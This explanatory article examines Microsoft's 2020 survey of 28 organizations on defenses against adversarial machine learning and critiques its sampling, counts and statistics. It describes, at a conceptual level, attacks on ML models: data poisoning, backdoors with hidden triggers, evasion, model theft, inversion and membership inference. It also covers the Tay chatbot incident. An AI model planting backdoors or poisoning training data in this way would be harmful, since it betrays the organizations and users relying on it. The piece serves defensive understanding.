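# Industry unpreparedness for adversarial machine learning: the 2020 Microsoft practitioner survey and what followed

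## What is adversarial machine learning, and why ask companies about it in 2020?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning (ML) systems and of defenses against them. An ML system is software that learns its behavior from data, together with the data, code and services around it. Attackers exploit that learning, for example by adding bad examples to the training data, which is called poisoning, or by querying a model enough times to copy it. The field is older than the current AI boom. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a program that generated signatures of computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter.

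By the end of the 2010s, researchers were publishing attacks faster than most engineers could read about them. Much less was known about what ordinary organizations were doing to protect themselves. To find out, Siva Kumar, Nyström and six colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most had no suitable tools.

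### How a model learns, and how to attack it

A bank that wants to block fraudulent card payments might start with records of several million past payments, each labeled fraudulent or legitimate. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's guesses match the labels as closely as possible. If the model then blocks electronics purchases made abroad at 3 a.m., it does so because of patterns in the records, not because a programmer wrote that rule. In deployment, the model scores each new payment, and the bank blocks the payment if the score is too high. Every few weeks, the bank retrains the model on fresh records.

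The Microsoft interviewers asked about eleven ways to attack a system like this. They took the list from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard that also covers six kinds of failure that need no attacker.

A patient fraudster can exploit retraining. Suppose he opens a few accounts, makes hundreds of small payments to an accomplice's shop, and never disputes them. The bank records the payments as legitimate and includes them in the next round of training, after which the filter treats the shop as safe. Corrupting a model by tampering with its training data is called poisoning. Even a small amount of tampering can have a large effect. In an experiment cited in Siva Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy, researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8 percent to a medical dataset, and the model's dose of the blood thinner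 warfarin changed by about 75 percent for half of the patients.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the bank pays a contractor to train its filter, a dishonest contractor could make the model approve any payment of exactly $41.17 to a certain type of merchant. The bank's tests wouldn't reveal this, because none of the test payments would contain the trigger. The taxonomy's example is a street sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign has a special sticker on it. Backdoors and poisoning overlap, since an attacker can also plant a backdoor through poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues treat "backdoor poisoning" as a form of poisoning, but the survey listed backdoors and poisoning as separate answers.

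In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input instead of the model. The fraudster splits a large purchase into smaller ones, or shifts the hour, until the fraud score drops below the bank's threshold. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. With images, the change can be noise too faint for a person to notice. In the physical version of the attack, the attacker alters a real object instead of a digital file. For example, the same bank might let customers log in with their faces, and researchers have built sunglasses that stop a face recognition system from recognizing the wearer.

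An attacker may also try to copy a model by submitting many inputs, recording the outputs, and training a substitute on them. This is model theft, which the survey calls model stealing and NIST calls model extraction. Researchers used 1,150 queries to recover a credit-risk model from BigML, a commercial ML service, in under ten minutes. A thief with a copy of the bank's fraud filter could test ways to evade it without the bank seeing the attempts.

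Two further attacks expose information about the people in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs private features of the records. In the example Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers with only a person's name and access to a face recognition model produced a picture that let crowd workers pick that person out of a line-up with 95 percent accuracy. Those researchers also used a decision tree trained on a survey about how people like their steak to infer which respondents had admitted to cheating on a partner. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set, which can reveal sensitive information if the set is a list of fraud victims or of patients with one disease.

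Reprogramming means crafting inputs that make a model do a job its owner never intended. Researchers got an image classifier to count squares, and speculated that spammers could make a cloud photo service solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Reprogramming a fraud filter, by contrast, has no obvious benefit for an attacker.

The last three attacks come through suppliers. A malicious ML provider, hired to build or host the bank's model, can query it and recover the bank's customer data. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with a ready-made model that the bank downloads and adapts. This was a realistic worry in 2019. Researchers checking the public collection of models for Caffe, an ML toolkit, found one whose digital fingerprint did not match the published one, and 22 with no fingerprint to check. The third attack exploits flawed software dependencies. The filter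 runs on ordinary code libraries, and a bug in one of them, such as a buffer overflow (input that spills past the memory set aside for it), can let an attacker control the result without touching the model.

The taxonomy also classifies each attack by whether the attacker breaks the usual technical rules of access. Seven of the eleven attacks (poisoning, both kinds of evasion, model theft, model inversion, membership inference and reprogramming) need only the access of a normal user. Backdoors and the three supplier attacks involve a breach or an abuse of trust. This is probably the best single reason to ask companies about adversarial machine learning separately, because a security team can be very good at spotting intruders and still miss a customer who sends odd but permitted queries. When Siva Kumar and colleagues tried the taxonomy out on software developers and lawyers, they found that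 people kept translating ML failures into familiar attacks such as data exfiltration, the copying of files out of a network.

### Tay

The best-known case in 2020 was Microsoft's own chatbot, Tay, which the company released in March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps. Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old and was meant to learn from its conversations. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," Microsoft researcher Kati London had told BuzzFeed News, in *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Tay gained more than 50,000 followers and sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Users, some of them organizing on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, fed it racist and antisemitic material, and Tay soon denied the Holocaust and called for a race war. Microsoft first deleted the worst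 tweets. It then took Tay offline, in less than 16 hours according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university case study.

The taxonomy classifies Tay as a case of poisoning, on the grounds that Microsoft trained the system on a fraction of past conversations, which let hostile users taint later ones. But poisoning doesn't explain many of the most shocking tweets, which came from a "repeat after me" game in which the bot echoed whatever a user typed. Echoing requires no change to the model. Other replies are harder to explain as echoes. A reporter for MIT Technology Review got a vile answer to a remark about Taylor Swift and Katy Perry, though that one answer doesn't show whether the cause was that day's trolls or the data Tay started with. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. BuzzFeed News noted that the company had released similar bots in China and Japan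 without a similar incident.

Tay gave the industry a public example of an ML system that outsiders had turned against its owner without hacking anything. Microsoft's remedy was crude. It switched the Twitter bot off, but as Siva Kumar and colleagues point out in the survey paper, a company may not be able to do that with a model already installed on customers' devices.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

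The survey's standard for preparedness came from conventional software, specifically the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft's set of practices for building security into a product from its design through the response to attacks after release.

The SDL grew out of worm attacks on Microsoft's software in 2001. On July 13, Microsoft learned of a worm called Code Red, which infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to an ABC News figure cited in Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. The worm exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server, caused by a single-line error in code that ran by default. Another worm, Nimda, followed, and in January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo that made security a company-wide priority.

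Microsoft then stopped work on Windows. The survey paper simplifies this slightly, describing a two-month halt to all new software from January 2002. Steve Lipner, then the company's director of security assurance, gave a fuller account in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* (Stevenson, 2002). In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff in writing secure code. From February 1 until the end of March, those staff did nothing but look for security problems. The teams behind Office, SQL Server and other products each did the same for one to two months between March and the summer. The halt seems to have run longer than planned, since *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) described it in February as a one-month suspension.

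Over the next three years Microsoft turned this emergency into a routine, which *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes phase by phase. At the design stage, a team does threat modeling, which means listing what the software must protect and every interface through which an attacker could reach it, estimating the risks and choosing countermeasures. While writing the code, the team runs tools that scan it for known kinds of error and "fuzzing" tools that feed the program malformed input, and people review the code by hand. Before release, a separate security team does a final review. After release, staff answer reports of new flaws and trace each to its cause. Microsoft's security team thought threat modeling was the most valuable of these steps.

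Lipner and Howard wrote that it was too early to say conclusively whether the SDL worked, though early counts of security bulletins were encouraging. According to later figures in the survey paper, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 percent from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91 percent from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. These figures cover only one company's products, and much besides the SDL changed between versions, but they are still better evidence than anyone had for a way of securing ML.

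The SDL was a practical yardstick because all 28 organizations already knew it in its conventional form. Siva Kumar and colleagues call it the de facto process in industry, with 122 organizations using it "in some form", including Google, IBM, Facebook and Netflix. That number comes from BSIMM, a study of software security programs in general, so "in some form" is a loose description. The SDL also covers both groups they wanted to hear from, the developers who build models and the security staff who respond when something goes wrong.

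The SDL also appealed because it allows imperfect solutions. The survey paper's example is an outdated random number generator, which is unacceptable for protecting secrets but good enough for numbering the processes in an operating system. This flexibility suited adversarial machine learning. In a 2019 talk, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had argued that attackers broke defenses so easily that the field resembled cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it mathematical foundations. Even if no defense against evasion holds up for long, a company can still keep logs, rank its risks and decide in advance who will respond.

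The choice of the SDL as the standard also had something to do with where the authors worked. One of them, John Lambert, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he had been at the meeting with Gates where they discussed the need for a memo on security. By November 2019 Microsoft had used the taxonomy to amend its SDL, so that its engineers had a threat model to work through before putting an ML system into production and its incident responders had a standard way to classify ML vulnerabilities. Microsoft was therefore measuring other organizations against a process that it had invented and had just extended. That doesn't make the standard wrong, but a bank whose fraud analysts watched for strange patterns by hand might have had some real protection that an SDL checklist would miss.

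### Why companies might have been ready

In early 2020 it was reasonable to expect that at least the larger organizations had begun protecting their ML systems from attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks in the two years before their taxonomy. Google and IBM had announced efforts to secure ML systems, and in February 2019 Microsoft (2019) released a paper on protecting its own AI from "abuse, trolling, and extraction". The same month, the research firm Gartner published its first report on the subject, telling business software managers to prepare for data corruption, model theft and adversarial examples.

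The survey paper opens with reasons for optimism that vary in strength. It notes that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced "some degree of adversarial attacks" in the previous three years. The incidents it cites are milder than that suggests. Researchers had built objects that fooled an image classifier, composed music that kept a voice assistant from hearing its wake word, and probed Tesla's Autopilot in a security study. Only the incident with Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, involved hostile members of the public. A security chief who read the list closely could have concluded that such attacks were possible without expecting one on her company soon.

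Companies seemed to face growing outside pressure to secure their machine learning (ML) systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose certificates many businesses want, had a committee working on AI, and the Microsoft researchers expected it to produce criteria for certifying the security of ML systems. The European Union had issued a checklist for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, which the researchers took as a sign that governments would eventually require secure ML. But the ISO criteria were still in preparation and the EU guidelines were voluntary, so in early 2020 a company could ignore both without penalty.

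Their remaining reason was growing investment in ML. The consultancy PwC had forecast a 39 percent increase in 2020, and Siva Kumar and colleagues thought it "only natural" that organizations would protect what was becoming central to their business. That might hold for a company that already sees its models as targets for theft or sabotage. For other companies, the growth meant more models in use, and the forecast covered spending on machine learning in general, not on defending it.

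## Who was interviewed, and how unprepared were they?

All 28 organizations told the Microsoft researchers that the security of AI systems was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of adversarial ML attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues report in the survey paper's introduction that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems, but later in the paper they give the figure as 22 of 25.

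By either figure, most of these organizations were unprepared. It is harder to judge whether other companies were too, because the researchers didn't explain how they chose the 28 or publish their questions.

### The 28 organizations

The sample ranged from Fortune 500 companies to small businesses and included nonprofits and four government bodies. Eighteen of the 28 organizations had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers did not name any of the 28.

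The researchers counted 22 organizations in fields where security is especially sensitive: finance, consulting, cybersecurity, health care and government. The other six worked in social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation. But the paper's table of sectors lists 23 organizations in the sensitive fields, which brings the total to 29 instead of 28. Perhaps the researchers listed one firm under two headings, such as a consultancy that specializes in security, or the number is a typo. The discrepancy is harmless by itself, but the paper's best-known result is also a count of a few organizations, and it has a similar problem.

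At each organization, the researchers interviewed the person in charge of building ML models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure. In a small organization, one person could hold both jobs. Covering both roles made sense because neither person could say alone whether the organization would notice a poisoning attack. At a bank, for example, the data scientist knows how often the fraud filter is retrained and on which payment records, while the security chief knows whether anyone is watching for strange activity. However, the researchers report only one answer per organization and don't explain what they recorded when the two people disagreed.

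Sixteen organizations built their models with frameworks such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, which are free code libraries that handle the mathematics of training. Ten used cloud services, where a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google runs the model and customers send it data and get answers back. Only two built their ML systems from scratch. The other 26 relied on outside code or models for the core of their systems, which affected whom they held responsible for security.

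### What they said about their defenses

The unanimous answer that AI security is important is weak evidence of concern, because saying so to an interviewer from Microsoft requires no commitment and saying anything else would be awkward. The six organizations that were ready to assign staff gave better evidence, because doing so would mean paying salaries, though even they were only stating an intention.

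For most of the security teams, the urgent problems were phishing and malware. One analyst said adversarial machine learning looked "futuristic". Microsoft's October 2020 blog post, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, reported "marked cognitive dissonance" among security analysts. That seems harsh, because an analyst who deals with phishing every day and has never knowingly seen an attack on a model has a decent reason to put phishing first, even if she agrees that the model matters to the business.

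If only five organizations knew the attacks well, then the other 23 were judging their defenses against something they didn't properly understand. This makes a "yes" from them less believable than a "no", since a security chief who has never heard of membership inference might think that a firewall and strong passwords protect the model.

Some respondents knew what they wanted to protect but not how. The head of security at one of the largest US banks told the interviewers, "We want to protect client information used in ML models", but admitted that the bank didn't know how. This wording comes from *The case for AI insurance*, a Harvard Business Review article that Siva Kumar wrote with Frank Nagle of Harvard. The survey paper words the remark slightly differently, so either the interviewers worked from notes or someone edited the quotation afterwards. The exact wording of other respondents'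 quotations may be unreliable too.

Security staff also tended to assume that the algorithms in popular frameworks were secure against adversarial attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that the staff were trusting the reputations of Google and Facebook, which had released TensorFlow and PyTorch. This kind of trust often makes sense in conventional security, because if Google fixes a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But such fixes help with only one of the eleven attacks on the interviewers' list, the one that exploits flawed software dependencies. They don't prevent poisoning, for example, where the code works correctly and the fault is in the training data.

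Organizations that used cloud services held their providers responsible for security. One respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and a robust platform. This is more defensible than trusting frameworks. A company that sends photographs to a ready-made face recognition service can't retrain the model, and the provider can more easily notice someone sending thousands of queries to copy it. Still, the customer decides what happens when the service gets a face wrong, for instance whether a large transfer needs a second check. The customer may also have to pay for the mistake. The article in Harvard Business Review warned that existing liability and anti-hacking laws might not cover every kind of AI failure, and that ordinary cyber insurance probably wouldn't cover damage to a company's brand.

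Neither the developers nor the security staff knew what to expect if someone attacked their models. A security manager at one of the four largest consulting groups told the interviewers that traditional software attacks were "a known unknown", whereas attacks on the firm's models were "unknown unknowns". Ransomware victims find out quickly, because the attacker has to ask for the money. But if a bank's fraud filter starts missing more fraud, someone may have poisoned the training data, criminals may have invented a new scam that the old records don't contain, or customers may have changed how they shop. An organization that can't tell these causes apart also can't count the attacks on its models, so having none on record would have been little reassurance.

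### 25 of 28, or 22 of 25?

The body of the survey paper gives a more detailed breakdown of the main result than the introduction. Of the 25 organizations that gave usable answers, 22 said that they didn't secure their ML systems and three said that they did. Another three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer.

The introduction appears to count the three government bodies as organizations without the right tools, since adding them to the 22 gives 25. But 25 is also the number of organizations that gave a usable answer, so someone could have copied the wrong number when writing the introduction. Nothing in the paper shows which explanation is right.

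If the introduction did count the three as "no", it had little justification. A government body might avoid the question because it has no defenses, or because it has some and would rather not describe them to a software company. The Microsoft blog post later said that all 25 unprepared organizations were "explicitly looking for guidance", which is even harder to justify for three that hadn't given a clear answer. The same post called the 28 organizations "businesses", although its next few sentences mention governments and nonprofits.

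Three organizations gave no usable answer, but how they are counted does not change the unprepared share much. Counting them as unprepared gives 25 of 28, or 89 percent. Leaving them out gives 22 of 25, or 88 percent. If all three were well defended, the share would be 22 of 28, or 79 percent. The best figure to quote is 22 of 25, with a note about the other three.

The wording is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The paper's text is about whether organizations have the right tools to secure their ML systems, but the table behind it records whether they secure those systems at all. A bank whose analysts review suspicious payments by hand every morning is doing something to secure its fraud filter, but it could truthfully say that it lacks the right tools. Another company might have downloaded a free library for testing models against attacks (the survey paper cites several) and never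 run it. The question about tools would probably have drawn more "no" answers than the question about security, because it sets a stricter standard.

The Harvard Business Review article gives a third version, in which 25 of the 28 organizations "didn't have a plan in place" for adversarial attacks. This is a different measure again, since an organization can write a plan without buying any tools, by deciding who will investigate a suspicious change in a model and who has the authority to switch the model off. Three different questions could have produced the same 25 organizations only by luck. More likely, the interviewers had a general conversation about preparedness at each organization, and the authors later summarized it in different words each time. The article says the researchers had "informally interviewed" the organizations, which supports this reading.

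### How precise is a result from 25 organizations?

Even with a perfectly worded question, 25 answers leave a lot to chance. If the researchers had drawn the 25 at random from all organizations that use ML, the usual margin-of-error formula would give a range of about 75 to 101 percent for the share that were unprepared. The top of that range is impossible because the formula works badly for small samples with lopsided results.

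The Wilson interval is a standard alternative. It includes every true share *p* that could plausibly have produced the observed 88 percent, which at the 95 percent level means every *p* for which

|0.88 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/25).

The usual cutoff for 95 percent confidence is 1.96, and the square root is the typical chance error in a sample of 25 when the true share is *p*. Both sides come to about 0.18 at *p* = 0.70 and about 0.078 at *p* = 0.958, so the interval runs from about 70 to 96 percent. The three ways of treating the government bodies compare as follows.

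| Treatment of the three government bodies | Unprepared | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as unprepared | 25 of 28 | 89% | 73% to 96% |
| Left out | 22 of 25 | 88% | 70% to 96% |
| Counted as prepared | 22 of 28 | 79% | 60% to 90% |

Every row supports the statement that most organizations were unprepared. None supports a claim as exact as "nine out of ten".

Yet these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the researchers did not report drawing their sample at random. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016) warns pollsters that the classical margin of error is too small for many surveys, if not most, because real samples depart from simple random selection. The margin also leaves out the errors that arise when a survey never reaches some kinds of respondent, or when some kinds refuse to take part.

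Errors of that sort can easily be larger than the interval. Suppose well-defended organizations were only a quarter as likely as undefended ones to agree to an interview, perhaps because their lawyers objected to discussing security with outsiders. A population with only 65 percent unprepared, which is below the interval, would then be expected to produce a sample with 88 percent unprepared. If undefended organizations were instead a quarter as likely to agree, the true share would be about 97 percent, which is above the interval. Interviewing 2,500 organizations in the same way would have narrowed the interval to a point or two on either side, but it would not have reduced this error.

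### Who was missing

Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their sample included no startups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and was weighted toward organizations in security-sensitive fields, including many security firms.

The lack of startups in the sample probably made industry look better prepared than it was. A company with 15 employees seldom has a security chief, let alone one with time to read about attacks such as model inversion. Startups that sell defenses for ML are exceptions, but a typical group of startups would likely have raised the share of unprepared organizations. The sample's tilt toward large organizations probably had a similar effect, since almost two thirds had more than 1,000 employees and larger organizations can more easily afford specialists.

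The many security firms in the sample could bias the result in either direction. They employ people whose job is to think about attackers, and some sell products that attackers want to fool. According to the Harvard Business Review article, researchers had already tricked an antivirus engine from the security company Cylance into passing a piece of ransomware as harmless. Such firms are probably better prepared than a food-processing company, in which case the sample understates how unprepared companies were in general. But a security firm may also have a stricter idea of what the right tools are, so it might answer "no" where a publisher with the same defenses would answer "yes".

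The geographic limit is harder to interpret. Companies elsewhere may have been under less pressure to secure their models, or they may have taken the threat more seriously. The survey has no evidence on this, so its result shouldn't be applied to companies in India or Japan.

Most of these limits, along with the 28 organizations' familiarity with the SDL, suggest that they were somewhat better prepared than average. But the researchers didn't describe how they found the organizations, and their method could easily outweigh these factors. Approaching companies that had asked Microsoft for help with ML security would fill the sample with organizations that knew they had a problem, while approaching companies known for their advanced ML would bias it in the opposite direction.

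### The missing interview protocol

The paper's publication history may explain some of what it leaves out about its method. The authors presented it on May 21, 2020 at IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020), a one-day event attached to a major academic security conference. The magazine article was already out by then. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), a Harvard institute with which Siva Kumar was affiliated, had announced it in April. The workshop allowed six pages of text and one of references, and the published paper fills all seven. Much of the text covers twelve gaps in the engineering of secure ML, which left little room for the method, although the authors could still have put the interview questions online.

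The paper doesn't give dates for the interviews. Workshop submissions were due on January 20, 2020, and final versions on March 9, so the interviews took place in early 2020 at the latest.

The 2020 paper omits much of what AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires survey researchers to disclose. The code requires the exact wording of questions, any script for a semi-structured interview, how participants were recruited and whether they were paid, the dates of the interviews and how long each one lasted. If the sample isn't random, researchers must either explain the model behind any measure of precision or say that they aren't offering one. Readers would need each missing item to repeat the survey or check it for bias, though it would be unfair to hold a 2020 security paper to a 2026 code for pollsters.

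The order of the questions, for example, could have affected how prepared the organizations appeared. At some point in each interview, the researchers asked which of the eleven attacks worried the respondents most. If they asked this before asking about defenses, a security chief who had just heard about several attacks for the first time would be more inclined to say that his organization lacked the right tools. If they asked about defenses first, he might have thought only of ordinary hacking and said that his organization had the right tools.

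The researchers also had to turn conversations into counts. They decided that three government bodies hadn't answered satisfactorily, so they must have had some standard for answers, which they presumably applied to the other 25 organizations too. Only three of those 25 counted as securing their ML systems. The share that didn't would have been 80 percent (20 of 25) if the researchers had been a little more generous with two borderline cases, and 100 percent if they had been stricter with the three.

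Other researchers have been more open about how they got from interviews to conclusions. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with 15 people at European organizations with fewer than 200 employees, describes how its researchers refined their categories for the answers until they reached good agreement. Their sample was even smaller than Microsoft's, and they stated that their findings "do not generalize beyond the sample".

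### Microsoft's interest in the answer

The IEEE (2020) proceedings list all eight authors as affiliated with Microsoft, but the workshop required anonymous submissions, so the reviewers weren't supposed to know this when they judged the paper.

Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits when others believe that they face a new kind of attack and have no tools against it. In January 2021 it announced that its security business had brought in $10 billion over the previous 12 months, over 40 percent more than a year earlier. Azure Sentinel, its cloud service for collecting and analyzing security alerts, had become available in September 2019 and had more than 9,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Security Business Exceeds $10B in Revenue* (2021). This financial interest could have led the interviewers to interpret an ambiguous answer as "no".

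The respondents had interests too. Microsoft also reported that 90 of the Fortune 100 used at least four of its security, compliance, identity and management products, so many of the large companies in the survey were probably its customers. Customers who want a supplier to build something have a reason to emphasize their need for it. But some security chiefs would be reluctant to admit a weakness to a large vendor, and would make their defenses sound better than they were. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire, which reduced both temptations.

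Microsoft also had a commercial reason to play down the problem, because it sold ML services in the cloud, and a finding that hardly anyone can protect an ML system is poor advertising for them. The authors asked academic researchers to help adapt the SDL to machine learning, and they used Microsoft's own embarrassment over Tay as an example. The discrepancy in the headline figure doesn't look like salesmanship either, since changing 22 of 25 to 25 of 28 raised the share of unprepared organizations by only about one percentage point.

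## Which attacks worried them most, and how firm is the ranking?

When the Microsoft researchers asked which attack would affect each organization most, poisoning came first with ten choices and model theft second with six. The interviewers had gone through the eleven attacks in their taxonomy with each organization and then let it pick only one. Siva Kumar and colleagues published the full count:

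| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion (altered digital inputs) | 2 |
| Evasion with physical objects | 0 |
| Reprogramming | 0 |
| Malicious ML provider recovering training data | 0 |
| Supply chain attack | 0 |
| Flawed software dependencies | 0 |

The choices add up to 29 for 28 organizations, and the paper's table of sectors also has one too many. Poisoning leads by four choices, so an error of one couldn't remove it from first place, but it could change the order of the attacks with three or four choices each.

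### The effect of a single choice

The table counts only each organization's top choice, so an attack that scored zero may still have worried some of them. Supply chain attacks would have scored zero even if all 28 organizations had ranked them second. The researchers noted that physical evasion "resonated with the respondents", yet no organization chose it. One ML engineer told them that no system is immune from spoofing, meaning inputs made to fool the model, and wanted to know the worst possible outcome. The engineer was asking about evasion, which only two organizations picked.

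Asking each organization for only its top choice can also put the wrong attack first. Suppose ten organizations rank poisoning first and the other 18 rank it last, while all 28 rank model theft first or second. Poisoning could still get the most first choices, even though 18 of the 28 fear theft more. Asking for a full ranking would have ruled this out and added a few minutes to each interview.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* avoided the problem by having practitioners rate each attack separately. Poisoning again came first, but evasion had the second-highest average and model theft tied for the lowest. The differences among the attacks below poisoning were small enough to be due to chance. The survey also questioned different people two years later, so the change of format may not be the only reason the order changed.

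Siva Kumar and colleagues asked respondents, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" This question covered only impact, though they explain elsewhere in the paper that risk depends on both impact and likelihood. For example, a bank might expect someone to copy its fraud filter every year with little loss, but choose poisoning because it would be ruinous, however unlikely. Few respondents could have judged likelihood anyway, since only five of the organizations had a working knowledge of these attacks.

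The order of the list may have mattered too. The first five attacks in Siva Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy are digital evasion, poisoning, model inversion, membership inference and model theft. Those five received 25 of the 29 choices, and of the six attacks further down, only backdoors received any. If the interviewers followed the taxonomy's order, some respondents may have settled on an answer before the list ended. But order can't be the whole explanation, because the first five are also among the best-known attacks, and digital evasion received few choices despite heading the list.

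### What respondents said, and what the researchers inferred

The paper gives reasons for the choices, but it mixes respondents' own words with the researchers' guesses.

The researchers suggested that poisoning had caught companies' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay", Microsoft's chatbot. Their evidence came from a medium-sized financial technology company that used ML to recommend tips and financial products. Its representative was "Worried about inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". This explains at most one company's concern. The interviewers may also have put Tay in the respondent's mind, since it is one of the taxonomy's two examples of poisoning.

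A more technical reason to fear poisoning was that it could get past defenses. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 percent by adding 3 percent poisoned data. The defender was screening out training examples that looked abnormal, but the attackers had placed the poisoned examples close together so that each one seemed to have normal neighbors. Some of the ten organizations may have had this sort of attack in mind, but the survey paper doesn't quote anyone who mentioned it.

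The evidence on model theft is more direct. A large retail organization said that it ran a proprietary algorithm and that "it would be worrisome if someone can reverse engineer it". Model theft causes this kind of loss, so we don't have to guess why the organization was worried. The paper's table of sectors has no heading for retail, so the researchers must have put this organization under another heading, such as food processing, or left it out.

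The researchers concluded that organizations "care most about attacks that can lead to potential breach of privacy", and quoted the bank that wanted to protect client information but had no plan for doing so. In that remark, the bank expressed concern about privacy but didn't compare it with anything else.

No respondent explained the zero for physical evasion. The researchers suggested it was because the organizations had no physical products such as cars or drones. That probably explains some of it, but a bank that lets customers log in with their faces is vulnerable too.

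### How the categories affect the order

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), a review of attacks and defenses, both treat backdoors as a variant of poisoning. Counted together, the four choices for backdoors and the ten for poisoning make 14, nearly half of the total.

The four organizations that chose backdoors may have been worried about suppliers rather than training data, since the taxonomy attributes backdoors to a malicious provider. That worry is closer to the supply chain attack, which nobody chose. The survey paper cites the same research, *BadNets*, as its example of both attacks. If the descriptions had been slightly different, some of the four might have chosen the supply chain attack instead.

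The list also split privacy concerns between model inversion and membership inference, so a hospital worried about its patients' records had to choose between them. A retailer worried about its algorithm had one obvious choice, model theft. Together, the two privacy attacks were chosen seven times, once more than model theft.

| Grouping | Result |
|---|---|
| As published | Poisoning 10, model theft 6, model inversion 4, backdoors 4, membership inference 3, evasion 2 |
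| Backdoors added to poisoning, and the two privacy attacks combined | Poisoning 14, privacy 7, model theft 6, evasion 2 |
| By what the attack compromises, according to the taxonomy | Confidentiality 13, integrity 12, both 4 |

Even with seven choices, privacy is well behind poisoning, so the researchers' remark that organizations cared most about privacy doesn't match their own table. It would match under a broader definition of privacy. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* counts model theft as a privacy attack because it extracts private information about the system, and this would bring privacy to 13. The last row of the table divides attacks in a similar way, and there attacks that expose secrets lead attacks that corrupt the model's behavior by one choice, with backdoors doing both. But Siva Kumar and colleagues described model theft as "another concern" after privacy,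 so they probably didn't have the broader definition in mind. Perhaps they were summarizing the tone of the conversations, in which people may have talked about customer data more than they voted for it.

### Chance

The sample is too small to establish that poisoning worried organizations more than model theft did. Poisoning was the first choice of ten of the 28 organizations (36 percent), and model theft was the first choice of six (21 percent). The 95 percent Wilson intervals are about 21 to 54 percent for poisoning and about 10 to 40 percent for model theft. Because these overlap, each attack could be the first choice of, for example, 30 percent of all organizations, and model theft could even be ahead.

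Overlapping intervals don't prove that two shares are equal, and they can overlap a little even when the difference is real. A more direct test uses only the 16 choices that went to one attack or the other. If organizations in general were equally likely to choose either, each of the 16 would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6, in either direction, would be

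2 × [C(16,10) + C(16,11) + … + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.45,

where C(16,*k*) is the number of ways to get *k* heads in 16 tosses. A lead like the one poisoning had would therefore turn up almost half the time by luck alone. If just two of the ten organizations had chosen model theft instead, the two attacks would have tied. Combining categories helps a little, since a split as uneven as the 14 to 7 between poisoning and privacy would occur by luck about 19 percent of the time.

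The lead over evasion is firmer. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time, although that figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence because it compares the top choice with an attack already known to have done badly. For the attacks that nobody chose, the interval for zero out of 28 extends to about 12 percent. As many as one organization in eight could therefore consider a supply chain attack the worst on the list, even though none in this small sample did.

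All of these calculations assume a random sample, which the researchers didn't report having. Ten of the organizations were cybersecurity firms, so that sector cast a disproportionate share of the votes. The researchers didn't publish the choices by sector, so we can't check whether those firms chose differently from the hospitals and banks.

### Two votes for evasion, more than 1,000 papers

Academic researchers had very different priorities. Carlini's (2018) reading list on evasion, last updated in November 2019, linked to a collection of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) reviewed just over 100 papers on poisoning from 15 years of research. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Carlini's collection was unfiltered and the review was selective, but that alone can't explain a tenfold gap. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML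 Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) put the whole field at more than 2,300 papers in six years.

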